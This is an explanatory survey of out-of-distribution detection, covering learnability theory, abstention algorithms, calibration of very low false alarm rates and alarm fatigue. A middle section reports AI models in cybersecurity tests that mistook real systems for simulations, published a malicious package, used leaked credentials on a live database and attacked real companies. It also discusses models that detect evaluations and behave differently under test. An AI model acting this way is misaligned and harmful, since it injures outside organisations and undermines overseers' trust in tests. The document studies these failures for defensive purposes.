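Systems are more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the brightness example, an error was about three times as likely on a moderately brightened photograph as on an original, and about ten times as likely at the strongest setting. But the system still labeled most of the moderately brightened photographs correctly, and discarding them all would lose the benefit of its ability to generalize.

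In a strict sense, almost every new image is unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test images hardly ever lie in the region between the training examples, because images have so many dimensions. A classifier that labels them correctly is already extrapolating. People rely on a language model to extrapolate whenever they make a request that its developers did not foresee. A detector that flagged every such request would limit the model to requests like those it was trained on. In MOOD, for example, the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations. Training with outlier exposure can cause a similar problem by making a classifier less accurate on unusual pictures of familiar objects.

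Guérin and colleagues mention another definition that counts a set of images as OOD only if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 75%, the moderately brightened photographs would be in-distribution and the brightest ones OOD. This definition tracks failure much more closely. However, it classifies whole sets of images, so it cannot identify which answer to withhold. It also requires correct answers for at least a sample of the images.

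### Familiar inputs that are dangerous

Some errors on familiar inputs are ordinary mistakes, such as mislabelling a cat. For an agent, danger can also come from a new combination of ordinary parts. Suppose a customer-service agent routinely looks up home addresses and posts replies on a public forum. Posting an address on the forum would be a serious breach of privacy, but a detector that scores each action separately would flag nothing.

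The same text can also have different consequences in different places. A command to delete all records is harmless in a practice copy of a database and disastrous in the live one. If nothing in the agent's input shows which database it is using, no score computed from that input can separate the two cases.

In several incidents in 2026, AI models treated real systems as practice ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much fuller assessment. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection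 open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked credentials, and the model used them to get into a security company's live database. The model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning.

The model had plenty of evidence that the system was real. Anthropic showed each tool result the model had received, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether they were real. The separate copies lacked the preceding context, so the comparison suggests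 that the context biased the model's reading of evidence it was able to interpret.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to the plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

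The other two incidents that Anthropic examined in depth went wrong differently. In one, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and attacked unrelated companies. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's.

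Anthropic does not report running a novelty detector on these incidents. It regularly runs tests of this kind before release, so the opening prompts would probably have looked familiar. Later steps were stranger, such as when Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which Anthropic considers an unlikely part of such an exercise. A detector fitted to normal runs might have flagged that search, but a high novelty score would not have shown whether the systems involved were real.

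Checks aimed at the danger itself had a better chance of working. According to Anthropic, the classifiers that block cyberattacks in one of its released models would have stopped all three of these incidents, but such tests normally run without them. Isolating the test environment, as intended, would have prevented all four. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

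Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested models in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The models were therefore outside their tested regime in these situations, although their task was routine.

### Suspecting a test and recognising one

The models in these incidents mistook real situations for tests. Developers also worry that a model will recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why a model might do so: to improve its chances of deployment, or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values.

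Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

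That figure measures how often the model flags a test as a suspected test. Whether it can recognise a test also depends on how often it flags real tasks. Suppose a model flags 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks. If it receives equal numbers of each, only 52% of its flags are correct, which is barely better than guessing. If it flags only 5% of real tasks, 95% of its flags are correct.

A model's stated reasons do not settle the question either. AISI also had an incident in July 2026, during a test with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid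 grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. That was true in the simulations, but the model had reasoned the same way in the original incident, where the people were real.

If a model can tell tests from real use, however, the two must differ. Suppose again that it classifies 96% of tests and 5% of real tasks as tests. Some set of inputs must then have a share of the tests at least 91 percentage points higher than its share of the real tasks, because otherwise no procedure could produce such different rates. The model has in effect detected a shift between the tested regime and real use. A novelty detector may miss that shift, because the clue could be a detail that its score might average out, such as a company name that sounds invented or a task that is too tidy.

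A small difference in text can go with a large difference in behaviour. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Such a line is unusual in a prompt, but one line has little effect on the average perplexity or embedding of a long text. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and the models were told they were being tested, which is easier than working it out.

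Models do not always look safer when they detect that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. What a model infers about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it detects the test.

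Researchers can also look for test awareness inside the model. Anthropic had a judge model rate whether internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the judge found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

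A model's internal activity might also reveal a distinction that its text leaves out. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated for 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, a tool that translates internal activity into words described the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up content.

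## Can the detection of unfamiliar inputs be guaranteed?

The results so far come from tests on unfamiliar inputs that researchers had collected. A guarantee would also have to cover inputs that nobody has collected. In the mathematical version of the problem, a learner (the algorithm that builds the detector) receives samples from the familiar source only. The finished detector then faces a mixture in which a share α of the inputs comes from an OOD source that the learner has never sampled. The risk is the share of all inputs on which the detector is wrong:

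risk = (1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × miss rate

Accepting everything gives a risk of α and flagging everything gives 1 − α, so a guarantee is useful only if it ensures a lower risk than either. Detection is learnable if some learner's risk approaches the best possible risk as the number of familiar samples grows. The learner has to achieve this for every pair of sources the operator considers possible, because the operator cannot tell from familiar samples which OOD source will turn up.

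### Why no detector works for every pair of sources

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no learner can succeed if every pair of familiar and OOD sources is possible. One obstacle is overlap, where both sources can produce the same input. Suppose a plain grey picture from a covered lens makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of OOD inputs. If 1% of all inputs are OOD, flagging grey pictures adds 9.9 percentage points to the risk, while accepting them adds only 0.5. If half of all inputs are OOD, flagging them adds 5 points and accepting them adds 25. The right choice therefore depends on α, the share of inputs that are OOD, which the learner cannot estimate from familiar samples.

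Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for the AUROC, which does not depend on α. For example, a familiar source might produce pictures A and B equally often, while one OOD source produces only A and another only B. A detector that scores A as more unfamiliar than B has an AUROC of 0.75 against the A source and 0.25 against the B source. Reversing the scores swaps the two values, and no ranking does well against both sources.

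Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. In ordinary learning, enough examples lead to a good rule if the class of possible rules has a finite VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "1 at or above some threshold, 0 below it" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Fang and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension does not ensure that enough examples lead to a good OOD detector when the sources never produce the same input, under mild conditions that common neural networks satisfy.

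For fully connected networks, a basic type of neural network, they showed that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different pictures. But a learner with no other information about the sources can safely accept only pictures in its training data, so the guarantee has no practical value.

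### Why a gap between the sources matters

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible. Detection is uniformly learnable if the same number of samples is enough to reach a given accuracy for every pair of sources. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always reaches that accuracy and stops, but the number of samples it needs depends on the sources and has no upper limit.

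They proved that even the weaker guarantee is impossible if the operator knows only that the sources do not overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner has drawn 1,000 of them. It cannot rule out that familiar inputs never fall in some gap one millionth wide, and that the OOD source always produces one number inside that gap. A thousand samples would miss any particular gap of that width at least 99.9% of the time, so they look the same with or without it. Because the gap could be anywhere, the learner can avoid misses only by flagging nearly every number between 0 and 1. If there is no gap, those flags are all false alarms. Drawing more samples does not help, because the gap could be even narrower.

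Every learner therefore has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) for some pair of sources. If half the inputs are OOD, this bound is 0.25, compared with a risk of 0.5 for accepting everything. If a tenth are OOD, it is 0.09, barely below the 0.1 for accepting everything. The proof also refuted Fang and colleagues' earlier conjecture that detection is learnable whenever the class of detectors is simple enough for ordinary learning and contains a detector that suits both sources.

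### Conditions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri then added assumptions. Their general learner accepts an input only if that input would not be OOD under any pair of sources that fits the assumptions and the samples. It never misses an OOD input, so its success depends only on whether its false alarms vanish as samples accumulate.

Detection is non-uniformly learnable if every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. It is uniformly learnable if the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size. Without that limit, familiar inputs could occupy any number of places far apart. For example, familiar inputs might be spread evenly over 200 such places and OOD inputs over another 100. A learner trained on 100 familiar inputs has then seen at most 100 of the 300 places, and the unseen ones include at least half of the familiar places. If it flags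 every unseen place, it flags at least half of all familiar inputs, but if it accepts them all, it misses every OOD input.

The same results hold without a fixed distance if the sources do not overlap and the probability density of one of them changes no faster than a known rate. If the OOD source meets this condition, its density is zero wherever familiar inputs occur and must stay low nearby, so few OOD inputs lie very close to familiar ones. This is one of the few results that allow near OOD.

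A third assumption is that the familiar region is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. The learner can then safely accept everything between its samples. This assumption is enough for single numbers but not in two or more dimensions. Nearly all the familiar inputs might lie on a circle, for example. A polygon through the samples touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector would flag almost every new input on the circle. Detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if the familiar source also has a density, which prevents it from concentrating on an edge. It is still not uniformly learnable, even if the region has a known size, because the inputs could be concentrated in an extremely thin band along the edge.

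### The price in samples

For sources separated by a distance, the detector is a nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 1. It accepts an input if a sample lies within τ of it and flags the input otherwise. If OOD inputs always lie more than 0.1 from familiar ones and τ is 0.1, the detector never misses an OOD input. Its only errors are false alarms on familiar inputs that have no sample within that distance.

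To avoid false alarms as well, the samples have to cover the whole familiar region. If familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, ten intervals of length 0.1 cover the range, and one sample in each is enough. Random samples sometimes land in the same interval, so it takes about 29 of them on average to reach all ten. In ten dimensions, the unit cube contains 10¹⁰ small cubes with sides of 0.1, so covering it takes on the order of 10 billion samples. Placing the samples perfectly would not reduce the number much, because each one covers a ten-dimensional ball of radius 0.1, which has a volume of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Covering the cube therefore takes at least 3.9 billion samples. If familiar inputs are spread evenly, tolerating a false alarm rate of 5% lowers this minimum only to about 3.7 billion.

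Garov and Chaudhuri's general bound grows in the same way. They divide a familiar region of diameter at most *R* in *n* dimensions into *M* small cubes, where *M* < (2√*n* *R*/τ)ⁿ. A sample of size (*M*/ε) log(*M*/ε) then keeps the false alarm rate below ε with high probability. The exponent *n* is the number of dimensions, and the image features that networks produce often have hundreds of dimensions.

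Detectors may need far fewer samples than this for real inputs, because real inputs may vary in only a few independent ways. Garov and Chaudhuri also point out that their theorems describe the worst pair of sources, whereas benchmarks are not designed by an adversary. They offer this as one reason detectors work better in practice than the theory suggests.

### Giving the learner the test inputs

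In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) obtained a guarantee by changing the problem. Their learner receives labelled training examples and an unlabelled batch of the inputs it will have to classify. It must make few mistakes on the test inputs it accepts and reject few familiar inputs. It does not have to identify which inputs are unfamiliar, so it may accept an unfamiliar input that it can label correctly.

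The learner needs the test inputs because almost any classifier gets some input wrong, and the test source might produce that input repeatedly. A detector fitted beforehand would accept every copy. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019. A single scan that shows COVID-19 may look normal, but many similar scans together are suspicious.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses this information as follows:

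1. It trains a classifier *h* that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Among the other rules in the class that also fit every training example, it finds the one that disagrees with *h* on the most test inputs it still accepts.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, it rejects every input on which they disagree and repeats step 2. Otherwise it stops.

Suppose the rules are thresholds, and the training examples at 1, 2 and 3 are labeled 0 while those at 7, 8 and 9 are labeled 1. The classifier *h* has its threshold at 5. The ten test inputs are 1.5, 2.5, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 7.5, 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0, and ε is 0.2. A threshold at 3.5 also fits the training examples but disagrees with *h* on the four test inputs between 4.0 and 4.6. That is 40% of the batch, more than ε, so Rejectron rejects everything from 3.5 up to 5. No other threshold that fits the training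 examples disagrees with *h* on any remaining test input, so the algorithm stops. The training examples do not determine the label of an input at 6 either, but Rejectron would still accept it because no test inputs fell near there.

The first guarantee follows from the stopping condition. The correct rule belongs to the class and fits all the training examples, so it is one of the alternatives that Rejectron searches. If *h* accepted and mislabelled more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs and Rejectron would not have stopped. The second guarantee holds because every alternative agrees with *h* on the training examples, so Rejectron never rejects a training example. New familiar inputs come from the same source, so it rarely rejects those either.

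For *n* training examples, *n* test inputs and a class with VC dimension *d*, Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron then rejects at most a share ε\* of new familiar inputs, and it accepts and mislabels at most 2ε\* of new inputs from the test source. With *d* = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, these limits are 3.4% and 6.8%. With a VC dimension of a million, which a neural network could easily have, reaching the same limits would require about 180 billion examples of each kind. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because for some classes the sum of the two rates must be at least proportional to √(*d*/*n*).

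A similar guarantee covers test inputs chosen by an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm. Neither version sets a fixed limit on how many test inputs Rejectron rejects. If 90% of the inputs come from the familiar source, it rejects at most about 10% plus ε\*, but if none do, it may reject them all.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejects those that are clearly test inputs. The training data were lower-case letters. In one test, half the inputs were capitals, and in another, half were barely altered copies of letters that the original classifier had mislabelled. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors and rejected few familiar letters in both tests. SelectiveNet, which does not use test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% in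 the test with capitals but failed in the test with altered copies.

Rejectron also relies on a procedure that always finds the rule with the fewest errors, which may take too much computation. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learners that may decline to act, newer algorithms avoid this problem by making assumptions only about the training distribution. One of them, in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), has an adjustable setting *R*. It rejects at most roughly 1/*R* of familiar inputs, but its error bound on accepted test inputs includes *R* times the classifier's training error. If the training error is 0.1%, setting *R* to 20 limits rejections to roughly 5% of familiar inputs and adds 2 percentage points to the error bound, while setting *R* to 100 limits them to roughly 1% and adds 10 points.

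### Inputs that arrive one at a time

An operator often has to decide about each input before the next one arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied this setting in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, using a stream of *T* inputs. At each step, an adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets the familiar source supply one. The learner answers 0 or 1 or abstains, then receives the correct label, but it is never told which inputs the adversary inserted. It is penalized for every wrong answer, but for abstaining only when the input came from the familiar source.

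Without the option to abstain, a learner cannot limit its mistakes even on thresholds, because the adversary can always insert an input from the range that earlier labels have not settled, where either answer may be wrong. A learner that abstains in that range makes no mistakes. It also abstains on few familiar inputs, because the unsettled range shrinks as they accumulate. The number of these wrong abstentions grows only with the logarithm of *T* and would be about 30 at most in a million inputs.

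This strategy is too cautious for richer classes. If the inputs with label 1 can form two separate intervals, and inputs from one of them are very rare, an undiscovered interval could lie almost anywhere. The learner would hardly ever be certain, so it has to risk some mistakes and learn from them. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues measures how much freedom the remaining rules have to label typical familiar inputs. It abstains if both answers would leave most of that freedom intact. Otherwise it gives the answer that leaves more, so that a mistake rules out many possibilities. This limits the expected number of mistakes to about *d*² log *T* and the expected number of wrong abstentions to 6*d*. With *d* = 10 and a million inputs, that is about 1,400 mistakes and 60 wrong abstentions, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

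Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the numbers in this example to 480 mistakes and an average of at most two wrong abstentions. Both results require the learner to know the familiar distribution exactly, not just to have samples from it.

Without that knowledge, the errors grow much faster. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proved that mistakes and wrong abstentions must then total at least on the order of √*T*, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary chooses its inputs in advance. Both kinds of error could grow roughly as *T* to the power 3/4. In November 2026 Blanchard and colleagues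 lowered this to √(*dT*), about 3,200 of each in the example before constant factors, and proved that no learner can do fundamentally better. If the adversary can react to the learner's answers, the guarantees so far cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. All these bounds allow some mistakes, so they offer little where a single mistake is irreparable. Other theorems on asking for help address that case.

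### Which assumptions fit images and language

A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible for some images. Fang and colleagues argue that detection is learnable when OOD pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The low miss rates on plant photographs fit this, but lookalikes such as the fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray leave little distance between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A classifier can also remove a distance that exists between the pictures themselves, as when a network gave dogs almost the same features as cats. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction while barely changing its average embedding. An operator cannot confirm a minimum distance using only familiar samples, because it also depends on inputs that have not arrived yet.

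Familiar pictures do not form a convex region in raw pixels. The point halfway between two photographs of dogs is a double exposure, which the familiar source would hardly ever produce. Researchers have not shown that the features of large networks form a convex region, or that the densities of those features change gradually at a known rate.

The batch of unlabelled inputs that Rejectron needs is easier to obtain, since a deployed system receives them all the time. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter for offensive images could run again each day and block some images in hindsight. Their other assumptions are more restrictive. The correct label must follow the same rule in training and in use, and that rule must belong to the class. Photos taken in fog may meet this condition, but a photo of an aeroplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier does not. If even the best rule in the class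 is wrong on 2% of inputs both in training and in use, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate and the rejection rate will both be below 5%. The proof also requires that training find the rule with the fewest errors, which nobody has shown for large neural networks.

The results for streams also require familiar inputs to arrive independently of one another, and most require the correct label after every answer. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch, where the correct label arrives automatically soon afterward. A language-model assistant rarely receives such feedback, and its answers are not a choice between two labels. An agent's inputs are also not independent, because its actions help determine what it encounters next.

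## How many false alarms arise at deployment scale, and how do people respond to them?

When dangerous inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous, and a detector catches half of those. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so only one flag in 2,000 is correct. The table shows the effect of lower rates. The last column gives the number of people needed to check every flag if each check takes five minutes and each person works eight hours a day.

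| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 1,042 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 105 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50 | 33% | 2 |

In general, if a share π of inputs is dangerous, and the detector flags a share *d* of the dangerous inputs and a share *a* of the harmless ones, then

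precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*a*)

Catching all 100 dangerous conversations at a 1% false alarm rate would only double the precision, to 0.1%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision nearly a hundredfold. The low precision would not show up on a benchmark with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations, where the detector that catches half the dangerous ones at a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 98%.

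The AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector will raise in deployment. It does not depend on how common dangerous conversations are, and it is almost unaffected by performance at very low false alarm rates. It equals the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 0.01% can contribute at most 0.0001. If the scores of harmless and dangerous conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches half the dangerous conversations at a 1% false alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.95, and one that catches half at 0.01% has an AUROC of 0.996. At those settings, with 10 million harmless conversations a day, the first detector raises 100,000 false alarms a day and the second raises 1,000.

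Most research on text detectors uses thresholds that would be unworkable at this scale. The main MOOD results are based on a false alarm rate of 1%, and the T3 results of Ganguly and colleagues are probably based on 5%. A 5% rate would mean 500,000 false alarms a day.

### Certifying a very low rate

An operator who needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01% must also show that the detector achieves it. Feng and colleagues set MOOD's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using 2,160 safe conversations, so the threshold depends on the 22 or so with the highest scores.

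*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the actual false alarm rate can vary with the sample of calibration inputs, the held-out familiar inputs that set the threshold. With *n* calibration inputs and a target rate of α, the actual rate follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. With 2,160 calibration conversations and a target of 1%, the actual rate lies between about 0.6% and 1.4% for 95% of samples, which in the example means 60,000 to 140,000 false alarms a day.

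The relative error in the estimated false-alarm rate depends on how many calibration inputs score above the threshold. About 100 are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Getting that many takes 10,000 harmless conversations for a target rate of 1%, and a million for a target of 0.01%. MOOD's 2,160 inputs are too few for a target of 0.01%, because on average only 0.2 of them would score above the threshold. The operator could set the threshold above all 2,160 scores, but could then conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.14%, which still allows up to 14,000 false alarms a day.

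Live traffic supplies millions of conversations, though nobody has confirmed that they are harmless. The share flagged still approximates the false alarm rate when false alarms far outnumber correct flags. In the example, a million random conversations include about ten dangerous ones, of which the detector flags five. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it also flags 100 harmless ones, so the share flagged is only slightly higher than the false alarm rate. At 0.001%, it would flag only ten harmless ones. Five of the 15 flags would then be correct, so someone would have to read the flagged conversations to work out the rate.

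### Conformal p-values

An operator can also convert each score into a p-value, which expresses how unusual the score would be for a familiar input. The conformal p-value does this by counting:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *S*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of a p-value this low. This is true for any score, so a crude one does not raise the false alarm rate, although it does make the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs.

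The argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, but it can fail when the inputs drift over time. For example, if the score rises with length and users start pasting in longer documents after calibration, harmless conversations will tend to rank near the top and receive p-values that are too low.

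An operator with a limited number of reviewers may care less about the false alarm rate than about the share of flags that are false. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, which is counted as zero when there are no flags. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call it a natural measure of error for tests on many inputs at once. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that must review each suspicious transaction by hand and perhaps telephone the customer.

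The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of *m* inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, where α is the false discovery rate the operator will accept, and flags the first *k* inputs. With 1,000 inputs and α = 10%, the limits are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and so on. Suppose the lowest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0012, and no later one meets its limit. The fourth is the last within its limit, 0.0004, so the procedure flags the first four inputs.

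All the p-values use the same calibration data, so an unlucky calibration set can make them all too low. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below α on average. Fisher's method, which pools the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any outliers, raises too many false alarms because it assumes the p-values are independent. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as the batch grows. An operator who uses Fisher's method to test a whole day's traffic against a small calibration set could easily run into this problem.

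Detecting rare dangers also requires a lot of calibration data. Suppose the operator of the assistant with 10 million daily conversations accepts that half the flags will be false. To flag 100 conversations, the procedure needs 100 p-values of at most 100 × 0.5 / 10,000,000, or 0.000005. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so this takes about 200,000 calibration conversations. With 2,160, the procedure would flag conversations only if more than 9,000 that day scored higher than every calibration conversation, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. The guarantee would still hold, because it applies to the average over calibration sets, and most sets would produce no flags.

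Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Higher p-values mean fewer flags, so a detector with this stronger guarantee misses more outliers.

### Alarms that arrive together

Even if the average number of alerts over a year is acceptable, there can be weeks when reviewers cannot keep up. This happened in hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert more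 than doubled, from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

The study did not check whether the alerts were correct. Many may have been, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But staff have to deal with correct alerts too, and the increase came when they had the least time.

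The same could happen to an AI developer without any emergency. Suppose a software update changes the format of 2% of the 10 million daily conversations, and the detector flags a tenth of them. That would add 20,000 false alarms a day to the usual 1,000.

### Flag rates of deployed classifiers

AI developers have published some flag rates for deployed systems. These systems screen for particular kinds of harm, not novelty, but their flag rates indicate what developers consider tolerable.

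In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025 they ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries. At 10 million queries a day, that would be up to 5,000 false alarms daily.

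The paper compares this rate with 0.38% for the system Anthropic had described a year earlier. Most of that improvement came before the new design, since the researchers' own version of the older type of system flagged only 0.073%. Two intermediate designs flagged even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more computation. The researchers had set the thresholds of the older type and of one intermediate design to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Both flagged a smaller share of real traffic, which in this case helped the operator. The rate was about a quarter lower for the older type and more than half lower for the intermediate design.

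Some groups of users can also face much higher rates than such averages suggest. The system includes a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. When the researchers tested the probe separately, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A chemist may therefore have far more than 0.05% of their requests refused.

For agents, even a low false-alarm rate per action adds up over a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions in employees' sessions. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 actions has a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

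OpenAI reports a much lower rate for a monitor of its internal coding agents. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. That is at most 0.01% of runs, or about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this is weak evidence about its miss rate because employees can report only what they notice.

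All these rates are far below the 1% false alarm rate at which Feng and colleagues measured the benefit of novelty detectors. At a rate of 0.05%, about one conversation in MOOD's safe test set would exceed the threshold, which is too few to test whether the benefit persists at such low rates.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alarms after hearing too many that do not matter. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive-care units over 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

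Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found 88.8% of them false. Brushing teeth could produce a signal that looked like a dangerous rhythm. Many true alarms needed no response. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, set off 168 true alarms, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment.

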